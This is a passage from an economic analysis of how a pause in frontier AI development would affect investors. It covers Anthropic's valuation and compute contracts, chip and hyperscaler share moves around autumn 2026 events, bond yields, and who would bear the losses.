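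Mowshowitz thinks the third-quarter slowdown occurred because Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals', partly because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, also mentions OpenAI's gains, along with a shortage of computing power and some customers' moves to cheaper open models. If Mowshowitz is right, better models bring a lab a lot of revenue, but some of it comes from other labs. A pause that covered every lab would stop labs from gaining revenue from each other by releasing better models, but the industry's total revenue would not fall by the amount of those gains. Evidence from one lab therefore tends to overstate how much the whole industry depends on capability growth.

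Surveys suggest that AI adoption could still grow a lot. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If every industry reached 60%, the number of businesses using AI would rise about 2.4-fold. Many employees who use AI do so infrequently. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it every day.

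If Anthropic's revenue also rose 2.4-fold, it would reach $163 billion, most of the way to the 2028 forecast. But businesses that have not yet adopted AI may have less use for it than software companies do. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230 each, so another thousand small businesses would add very little.

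Adoption may also be too slow to meet a 2028 target, since the Census figures are rising only gradually. And companies will pay more only if AI is worth the money to them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Doubling Anthropic's revenue through adoption alone seems possible but optimistic.

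Adoption alone could hardly produce the $908 billion of revenue in 2036. Even if revenue doubled by 2028, it would still have to grow almost 27% a year for eight years, with no new models and with rivals catching up. Anthropic's strategy instead depends on using AI to improve AI. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the steps towards that goal. Agents can already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a later stage, "closing the loop", they could build and train their successors, but the company gives no date for this.

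A ban on AI that builds better AI, such as the one Casar wants, would therefore directly impede Anthropic's strategy. Its effect on the share price is less clear. Damodaran's forecast reaches the offer value with revenue of about $1 trillion, which would require excellent products but not necessarily self-improving ones. Investors who expected Anthropic to build self-improving AI and keep the profits should have been willing to pay much more.

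### Better models without more chips

Chipmakers' shareholders face a further problem, because AI capabilities can grow without a matching rise in chip sales. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

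A training run of 10^26 operations is a small amount of work for a modern data centre. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 300,000 of them, about the capacity of the Colossus 1 site that Anthropic rents, could finish the run in roughly ten days. A law that limited only larger runs would have left most of Anthropic's 2026 models legal. It would have cost Anthropic's shareholders little and done little to slow capability growth.

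Under a strict limit on AI capability, Nvidia might lose its orders for research and training chips but keep those for inference chips.

Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use large amounts of it to find and test better algorithms. For Nvidia, the rules a pause sets for experiments could therefore matter more than its limit on finished models.

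### Whether markets expect AI to transform the economy

Share prices show what investors expect from particular companies. Interest rates give a better idea of whether they expect AI to transform the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders must offer savers a higher return. Economists often write the relationship like this:

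real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

The real rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If impatience is 1% and aversion is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11%. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They argued that fear of extinction should also raise real rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they might not live to see. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets expected neither such rapid growth nor extinction within 30 years.

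By November 2026, the ten-year yield had risen to about 5%. With inflation of 2% to 3%, that was a real rate of only 2% to 3%, which is consistent with ordinary growth. Government borrowing and the cost of building data centres can also push rates up, so this level is not clear evidence that investors expect faster growth.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the question more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect explosive growth sooner. In the standard model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

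Bond yields also respond to a lot of other news, and two years contain a limited number of major releases. The standard model treats everyone as one typical person, but yields might behave differently if AI made shareholders much richer and left most people's incomes unchanged. The study also covers AI models far weaker than those of 2026.

High share prices are compatible with ordinary bond yields because they don't require explosive economic growth. Anthropic could justify its price with revenue of $908 billion in 2036, which would be less than 1% of the world economy. The same is roughly true of the industry. Damodaran estimated that companies selling AI products and services would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion in ten years to justify their combined value of $5 trillion. That would make AI one of the world's largest industries, but it would not require the 30% yearly growth in McCluskey's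 scenario.

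## How share prices moved when restraint looked more likely in 2026

Reverse valuations depend on guesses about profits ten years away. Share prices offer another kind of evidence, because they show how investors reacted when restraint on AI looked more likely, as it did several times in autumn 2026. Chipmakers' shares fell sharply in September, after lab leaders called for a slowdown, and again in November, after voters elected opponents of data centres. Most hyperscalers' shares held up better both times. But the falls are a poor guide to what a pause would cost, because a lot of other news arrived on the same days and nobody knows how much more likely a pause became.

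### Estimating a loss from a price move

Researchers use an event study to estimate how news affected a share's price. They work out how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that normal move from the actual move when the news arrives. The difference is called the abnormal return. If it is much larger than the share's usual daily ups and downs, the news probably caused it.

For example, Nvidia fell 3.4% on 14 September while the S&P 500 fell 0.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the index, the market's fall accounts for about 1 percentage point of Nvidia's, leaving an abnormal return of −2.4%.

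This adjustment can go wrong when AI shares are moving the market. On 5 November Nvidia fell 9.3% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The same rule would attribute 8.8 points of Nvidia's fall to the market and only 0.5 points to news about AI, even though AI shares had dragged the market down.

A second step converts the price move into a conditional loss, the fall in value expected if a pause actually happens:

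conditional loss = price move ÷ change in the probability of a pause

If the chance of a pause rose by 15 percentage points, a 9% fall in share prices implies that shareholders would lose 60% in a pause. The implied loss is 30% if the chance rose by 30 points, and 180% if it rose by only 5. Shareholders cannot lose more than 100%, so in the last case something else must have caused at least part of the fall.

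The result is close to the loss a pause would cause, as a share of what the company would be worth with no risk of one. In the first section's example, a company's price fell 2.04%, from $98 to $96, when the chance of a pause rose by 5 percentage points. The formula gives a loss of 41%, close to the true 40%.

The method works best when the news is a surprise and no other relevant news comes out at the same time. It also needs a separate estimate of how much the news changed the probability of restraint, which is the hardest part for the events of 2026.

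### 3 September: a ban with little chance of passing

Sanders proposed the superintelligence ban on 3 September and renewed his demand for a pause. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Walker's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Investors seem to have ignored it. Nvidia was worth $5.55 trillion the next day, slightly more than the $5.49 trillion it had reached in late August, according to 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026) ("Talk of an AI slowdown hits chip shares").

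This is very weak evidence of what a pause would cost, because the announcement hardly changed the chance of one. The bill's full text was not yet public, and it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* when the details came out on 23 September. Suppose the announcement raised the chance of a pause by half a percentage point. Even if a pause would cut chipmakers' value by 56%, as McCluskey estimates, their shares should have fallen by only about 0.3%, too little to distinguish from a normal day's trading.

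OpenAI also released its Astra model on 3 September, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That could have pushed AI shares up and hidden a small fall.

### 14 September: a call for a slowdown

Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him over the weekend. On Monday all 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell. The table gives closing prices from 第一财经 and from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%* (2026) ("Philadelphia chip index plunges nearly 6% overnight"), except for the hyperscalers, whose morning prices come from Roytburg. The figures for Corning and the cybersecurity companies come from another 金融界 article.

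| Type of company | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.8%, Arm −9.7% |
| Memory-chip makers | Micron −5.3%, SK Hynix −7.6% |
| Makers of chip production and testing equipment | ASML −7.3%, Teradyne −13.3% |
| Optical networking suppliers | Coherent −12.7%, Corning −13.7% |
| Hyperscalers (morning) | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |
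| Cybersecurity companies | Palo Alto Networks +13.1%, CrowdStrike +13.9% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |

Shares in companies that make chipmaking equipment fell further than Nvidia's. This fits the earlier point that suppliers depend more on growth than on the current level of business, since a chipmaker that stops expanding needs few new machines. Shares in optical networking companies fell further still. These companies supply the fast connections between chips in large clusters, which training needs more than inference does, so investors may have been worried about training in particular.

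Luria said the hyperscalers gained because they could stop building and keep the cash. But prices were still moving that morning, so the gains may not have lasted until the close. AMD, for example, was down between 5% and 6% in the morning and finished down 4.4%.

The rise in cybersecurity shares suggests that investors were reacting both to Amodei's call for a slowdown and to the alarming demonstrations that had prompted it, of what AI models could do to computer systems. If the demonstrations made investors think AI was more powerful than they had assumed, investors had a reason to buy some AI shares as well as a reason to sell others. The fall in chipmakers' shares might then understate how much the prospect of a slowdown worried investors.

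Other news that day was bad for nearly all shares. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since October 2023, and oil rose after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 92%, according to 아이뉴스24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026) ("Chip shares plunge in New York"). This news cannot easily explain why the chip index fell 5.9% when the S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. High interest rates hurt fast-growing companies most, but shares in several software companies that are also valued on their expected growth rose.

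The fall was less unusual than it sounds. Chip shares had fallen at least as far on 1 July, and Nvidia had lost about 5% in the four trading days before Amodei's article appeared, more than it lost on the Monday.

Investors disagreed about what a slowdown would mean. 金融界 distinguishes between slower model releases, slower growth in the size of training runs, and cuts in data-centre spending. Slower releases would only delay some revenue, whereas spending cuts would reduce orders throughout the supply chain. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026) ("Chip and AI shares fall worldwide") reports that the research firm Bernstein told clients not to worry too much, because a slowdown was not a pause and demand for chips came more from inference.

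Chip shares soon recovered. Nvidia was worth $5.08 trillion at the close on 14 September and about $5.7 trillion in early October, a record. Investors may have decided that the labs would not slow down, or that a slowdown would not reduce orders. The recovery suggests that investors did not see a lasting increase in the risk of a costly pause, unless other good news outweighed it.

### 4–5 November: the midterm elections

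The US midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of Congress from January, and voters in Texas, Ohio and Georgia elected governors who had promised to restrict data centres. Shares in suppliers of power and electrical equipment fell first. On 4 November the power producer Vistra lost 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day, but almost all shares fell the next day.

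| Type of company | 4 November | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Power and electrical equipment | Vistra −14%, Vertiv −13% | GE Vernova −7.5% |
| Chip designers | Nvidia −3.2% | Nvidia −9.3%, Broadcom −10.4%, AMD −17.3% |
| Memory-chip makers | | Micron −17.5%, SanDisk −22.3% |
| CoreWeave and Oracle | CoreWeave fell | CoreWeave −9.8%, Oracle −6.9% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Some rose | Each −2% to −4% |
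| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% |

The figures for 4 November come mainly from Gioino. Those for 5 November come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and 郑 (2026), *英伟达市值两日蒸发超6000亿美元* ("Nvidia loses over $600 billion in two days"). 郑's two-day figures for Nvidia also imply its fall on 4 November.

Oracle fell further than the other four hyperscalers. It relies more on outside money to pay for its data centres, so stopping construction would free up less of its own cash. The other four fell less than the S&P 500, which again suggests that investors thought suppliers had more to lose than their biggest customers.

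News reports gave several totals for the day's losses, each covering a different group of shares. The often repeated $3 trillion is for US shares in general and comes from an article that Gioino wrote before trading ended. It still looks about right, because the companies in the S&P 500 were worth nearly $70 trillion and 4.4% of that is about $3 trillion. Stanciuc's $2.3 trillion is for only the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout* (Mollman, 2026) gives a figure of about $1 trillion for the seven largest technology companies. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

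Reports also conflict on how far the selling spread. Gioino found four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors up during the afternoon, but Mollman reports that all eleven closed lower.

Bond yields and the economy can't explain the fall. The ten-year yield fell that day from 4.90% to 4.84%, and new figures on unemployment and productivity were encouraging, though oil prices rebounded after a steep drop the day before. Company results were mixed. Qualcomm and Arm lost about 11% after disappointing results, while AMD lost 17% even though it had just forecast revenue growth of more than 80% for the next year.

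AI shares were already vulnerable when the elections added to investors' worries. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the shares had been swinging for months because investors feared that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction and that prices were already in a bubble.

Lenders may have forced some of the selling, as McCluskey expects them to do at the start of a pause. No figure for forced selling on 5 November seems to exist, but the day had some of the usual signs. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, rose by more than 65%, and the South Korean exchange halted trading at times. Prices tend to rebound after forced selling, and the next day AMD rose about 11%, Micron 5% and Nvidia 3%.

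*AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 had recovered most of the loss by 11 November. The newly elected governors had not changed their promises in the meantime, so either investors had come to think the promises would matter less, or much of the fall on 5 November had other causes.

### How much data-centre capacity was at risk

The promises concerned data-centre moratoriums, not limits on training. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to stop new construction and end tax breaks for developers. Amy Acton in Ohio wanted a moratorium unless developers covered their utility costs, used union labour and met environmental standards. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia promised a temporary halt while the state studied the industry's effects. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* that governors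 directly influence permits and tax incentives, though some of these measures may need state legislatures' approval.

Representative Yassamin Ansari called on House Democrats to make a pause in AI development their top priority on their first day in control, 郑 reports. But Trump could veto a pause, and on 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence.

On 5 November the bank Goldman Sachs said that the results could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data centres. Other estimates differ:

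| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in 郑 | Planned US expansion that the results could affect | About 45%, including 25% in Texas |
| Wells Fargo, in Mollman | Planned US capacity in Texas | 27% |
| *The National* | Planned US capacity in states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans | 37% |
| Orennia, an energy analytics firm | Planned US capacity at new risk | 191 gigawatts |

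*Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026) contains the estimate in *The National*, and *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) contains Orennia's. The Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo figures for Texas agree if Goldman's 25% is a share of all planned US expansion. In that case, Texas would account for more than half of the capacity at risk.

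Orennia's total looks far too high as a measure of what the industry might lose. Three days before Orennia's warning, Goldman Sachs forecast that all the world's data centres would reach 273 gigawatts by 2030. Orennia's count for a few American states would be 70% of that. Developers often apply for power in several places and build in one, so much of the capacity "at risk" would probably never have been built. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that Vistra's chief executive, James Burke, said speculation had inflated the queues for grid connections across the country, especially in Texas.

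A moratorium would also take time to reduce chip sales. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expected 33.8 gigawatts of datacenter capacity to open in the 20 leading states in 2027, and found that builders had already started on roughly three quarters of it. They expected the country to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which was not yet under construction.

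Investors should also have known about part of the risk before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had stopped approving new grid connections for data centres in August and later told regulators to pause new permits until they finished their audits. Two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to American construction. Hinojosa's victory made a long freeze more likely, but the chance was already well above zero.

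For these reasons, putting November's falls and the chance of a training pause into the formula would give a meaningless answer. At best, the falls show what investors thought losing some future data centres would cost, and they probably overstate even that.

### Huang's departure and return

Nvidia's largest share-price moves that autumn were unrelated to restraint. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week before he returned, even though its quarterly revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The table combines published market values with a few calculated from percentage changes.

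| Date | Nvidia's market value | Change from the row above | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | About $5.7 trillion | | Record high |
| 3 November | $4.98 trillion | −$0.72 trillion | Doubts about AI profits |
| 5 November | $4.38 trillion | −$0.60 trillion | Midterm results |
| 13 November | $3.94 trillion | −$0.44 trillion | Brief rebound, then Huang's resignation |
| 20 November | $3.03 trillion | −$0.91 trillion | Nvidia without Huang, and a wider fall in chip shares |
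| 23 November | $3.99 trillion | +$0.95 trillion | Huang's return |

Less than a quarter of Nvidia's fall between early October and 20 November came in the two days after the elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the rebound on 23 November at 33%, while the market values imply 31% or 32%. Either way, one executive's return added more to Nvidia's value than the midterms had removed.

The S&P 500 gained about 5% on 23 November, or roughly $3 trillion, and Nvidia accounted for less than a third of that. The index had lost about $8 trillion since its record on 6 October, so it was still about $5 trillion below that peak. By 1 December the index was 5.3% below its record, and Nvidia, which had nearly halved, was about 34% below its own. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributes the autumn fall mainly to worries that AI would not bring in enough profit or productivity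 to justify the investment. That explanation supports the view that AI shares were overpriced more than the view that investors feared a pause.

### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

Chip and power shares had also plunged in January 2025, when there was no prospect of restraint. That month the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

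On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The power producers Vistra and Constellation Energy fell 28% and 21%. Microsoft fell 2% and Alphabet 4%, but Meta rose 2%.

This is much the same pattern as in autumn 2026, when suppliers' shares fell heavily and those of their largest customers did not. Yet DeepSeek's news was almost the opposite of a pause, because it suggested that labs could build good models more cheaply than previously thought. Each episode threatened orders for new data centres. The pattern of falls on 14 September or 5 November therefore does not prove that investors feared restraint on AI. They would probably have sold the same shares if they had expected spending to fall for any other reason.

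The comparison does support one part of Luria's argument. Investors have reacted three times to a possible slowdown in data-centre spending, each time treating chip and power companies as the main losers. A pause in training would also reduce spending on chips, so chipmakers' shares would very probably fall, though how far is less certain. Nvidia regained most of its DeepSeek loss within a month, and labs then spent far more on chips than before. Labs could not increase their chip spending like that after a binding pause.

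### Testing McCluskey's estimates against the falls

If a single change in the chance of a pause had moved all these shares, each group should have fallen in proportion to its expected loss from a pause. We can check this by dividing each group's fall by McCluskey's estimate of its loss, which gives the rise in the chance of a pause that would explain the fall. The table uses Nvidia for chipmakers on 5 November because the available chip index figures for that day are from before the close.

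| Group | McCluskey's estimated loss | 14 September: fall, and rise in chance needed | 5 November: fall, and rise in chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 56% | 5.9%, 10 points | 9.3%, 17 points |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | Most rose, none | 2% to 4%, 6 to 12 points |
| S&P 500 | 28% | 0.5%, 2 points | 4.4%, 16 points |

The September figures are inconsistent. The hyperscalers' gains are evidence against McCluskey's estimates, and the S&P 500 also fell much less than those estimates imply.

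The figures for November agree much better, particularly for Nvidia and the S&P 500. But they would mean that investors raised their estimate of the chance of an international pause by 16 or 17 percentage points in one day because of elections for governors and Congress, even though Trump could still veto federal bills for two more years. AMD's 17% fall would need a rise of 31 points. A shock to data-centre construction, made worse by forced selling, is a more believable explanation.

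We might still learn something about a real pause from the November fall, because the overreaction and recovery that McCluskey predicts seem to have happened on a much smaller scale between 5 and 11 November. If the first days of a pause went the same way, the initial fall would be larger than the lasting loss, but it is the initial fall that would make the headlines and that shareholders would complain about to politicians.

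### Prediction markets and formal studies

The best source for the missing probability would be a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price of a bet shows the odds. On 10 October, traders on Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The S&P 500 had risen 0.6% in the last trading session before 10 October and was close to its record.

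If investors had believed those odds and thought a pause at Anthropic would cut chipmakers' value by 20%, chip shares should have been about 8% lower than without the risk. One reading is not enough to tell whether they were. But a 40% chance of an event that the article called a threat to the whole chip supply chain evidently did not frighten investors in the wider market. They may have doubted the odds, since a few bets can set the price in a prediction market. They may also have thought that other labs would buy the chips Anthropic did not need, as Ives had argued a month earlier.

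Polymarket's question was about one company stopping voluntarily, possibly for a short time, but the formula requires the odds of a binding pause just before and just after each piece of news. Suppose those odds had risen from 5% to 15% over the weekend of Amodei's article. The chip index fell 5.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500 that Monday, so the implied loss for chipmakers from a pause would be 54%. If the odds had risen to 35% instead, the implied loss would be 18%.

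A formal event study would also average over many events, which would reduce the effect of oil prices, company results and resignations on the estimate. Andrews and Farboodi could do this with bond yields because labs often release new models. News that clearly changes the odds of a binding pause is much rarer. Votes on the federal bills in 2027 could provide better tests, particularly if a vote is close and investors learn the result at a known time.

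## Who would bear the losses, and whether they would oppose restraint

Even large losses from a pause might not lead to strong political opposition if they were spread widely. Millions of savers might each lose a little and never campaign about it, while a few suppliers could lose enough to make a long fight worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little. Chipmakers, their lenders and the frontier labs are all small groups with a lot at stake, yet in 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, as long as their rivals slowed down too.

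### Who owns Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stakes were worth $161 billion and $147 billion, about six times what Amazon and Google had paid. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in a private placement. As a result, many of the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power now own part of it.

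These stakes are small compared with the rest of Amazon's and Google's businesses. If a pause cut Anthropic's value by 65%, as in the earlier calculation with revenue flat until 2028, Amazon would lose about $105 billion, less than 4% of its own market value. Google's parent, Alphabet, would lose about $96 billion, or 3%. The effect on reported profits could be larger. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and a fall in Anthropic's value would turn such gains into losses.

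Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

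Anthropic's biggest outside investors therefore have little formal power to stop it from supporting a pause, but they do have commercial power. Lichtenberg reports that 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces.

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), so a fall in the share price would cost them less personally, though it would leave them less to give. Employees may be more vulnerable than the founders or the cloud companies, because their pay and much of their savings can depend on the same company.

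### Households, pensions and foreign investors

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 58% of American families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and half of those families held less than about $52,000. Share prices have roughly doubled since 2022, so typical holdings are probably larger now. The richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold.

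Many of these families own AI shares without having chosen them, because index funds buy every company in an index, usually in proportion to its size. In late November 2026, Nvidia made up about 6% of the S&P 500, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together made up another 15%.

Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose $27,800 at the start of McCluskey's pause and would still be down $17,600 a year later. The loss would be much smaller if Luria is right that the cloud companies would lose little. A 56% fall in Nvidia's shares would cost this saver about $3,500, and falls at other chipmakers would add to that. Losing $27,800 might well turn a saver against a pause, especially one close to retirement, but a loss of a few thousand dollars would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad month.

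Members of a traditional pension scheme would lose nothing at first, because the scheme promises them fixed payments. Their employer would have to cover any shortfall, or taxpayers would if the members worked for the government.

Some funds have made much bigger bets. Cape Fear Advisors found one fund that had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic before the company went public. A 65% fall in Anthropic's value would cost that fund's investors about 12% of their money.

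Foreign investors would also lose heavily. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell 13% on the Monday after Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Nvidia fell about a quarter as much. After the November elections, South Korea's finance minister warned that losses on the American market could spread.

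Foreign shareholders' governments could make an international pause harder to agree on, even though the shareholders themselves cannot vote in American elections. South Korea makes memory chips, Taiwan makes most advanced processors and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. These countries' help would make a pause easier to enforce, but their export industries would be among the main losers.

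### Payments that would continue during a pause

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with Anthropic. Its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

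The commitments run for almost two decades. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining $449 billion or so falls between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

Anthropic might just be able to meet its commitments if a pause froze its revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. It would take in about $289 billion by the end of 2030, on top of the $251 billion it has from its September cash holdings and the November share sales. The commitments would use up $452 billion. Staff and other non-computing costs would take roughly another $96 billion if they stayed at their third-quarter level. Anthropic would then be about $8 billion short, which it could probably borrow, and its yearly payments would fall after 2030. If a price war cut revenue by a fifth, the shortfall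 would be about $65 billion.

This calculation leaves out one large agreement. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to use Google chips worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031, and that the filing's table of obligations does not include this agreement.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. That should protect the company from an ordinary shortfall in growth, but a pause could be worse than anything in its forecasts.

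### What could release Anthropic from its contracts

Some of Anthropic's contracts would be much easier to leave than others. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean. Those for SpaceX, xAI's parent company, come from inter.capital, an investor's website.

| Supplier | Commitment | Contract ends | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | None reported |
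| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Amazon seriously breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Microsoft breaks the contract, or has not yet delivered the capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | May 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX contract protects the supplier far less. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so about $37 billion remained to be paid in early December. But Anthropic could leave with 90 days' notice, after paying less than $4 billion of that, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant.

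The reported ways out do not include a change in the law. American courts sometimes excuse a company from a contract if a new law makes it impracticable to carry out or destroys its main purpose. A training pause would probably do neither, because Anthropic could still pay for the computing power and use it for inference.

If a cap on total computing power stopped Microsoft from delivering capacity, Anthropic could cancel that part of the contract and Microsoft would bear the loss. A data-centre moratorium could have the same effect by delaying construction. Anthropic's shareholders might therefore prefer either measure to a training pause, while the cloud companies' shareholders would prefer a training pause.

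Suppliers might also agree to accept less. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more at the offer price than the minimum Amazon will receive under the contract. If Amazon insisted on full payment and drove Anthropic into bankruptcy, it could lose both the value of its stake and the contract payments. A supplier that owned no shares in Anthropic would have less reason to compromise.

If Anthropic pays Amazon for computing it doesn't need, an index fund that owns both companies loses on one holding and gains on the other. The contracts matter much more to founders and employees, whose wealth is mostly in one company, and to lenders, who share in the losses but not the gains.

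### How borrowing spreads a loss

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from its shareholders and $8 billion from lenders, and a pause cuts the data centre's value to $5 billion. If the company has no other assets, its shareholders lose their $2 billion and its lenders lose $3 billion. The lenders may then struggle to repay their own creditors, or may stop lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI. If shareholders had paid for everything, they would have lost the whole $5 billion, but the losses would mostly not have spread to others.

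The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* puts borrowing by large AI technology companies at an average of $32 billion a year between 2015 and 2024, and at $75 billion in September and October 2025 alone.

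Most of these bonds would probably still be repaid after a pause. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can repay their debts from their other businesses. Oracle's bondholders would face a greater risk of loss.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, could be riskier because it often depends on a single project. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a $36 billion loan that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging, though there was not yet any public confirmation that the deal had closed. A new company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Investors would buy three classes of notes, and the riskiest class, worth $4.5 billion, would normally take the first losses. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would protect the safer notes against part of any fall in the chips' value.

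If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worth only half their cost, the loss would be about $18 billion. Holders of the riskiest notes would absorb only a quarter of it. The rest would fall on Broadcom and on the owners of the safer notes, who may have thought they were lending against collateral as dependable as an aircraft or an office building. Pension funds and insurers often buy this kind of debt, so savers could lose money on AI through investments that look unrelated to it.

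Lenders may be more effective opponents of a pause than shareholders. There are fewer of them, they know how much each borrower owes, and they deal regularly with the regulators who worry about bank failures. But lenders to the hyperscalers have little to gain from the construction of more data centers. A bondholder receives the same interest whether Microsoft doubles its profits or just stays solvent, and might welcome a pause that makes Microsoft spend more cautiously.

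### Political pressure without lobbying

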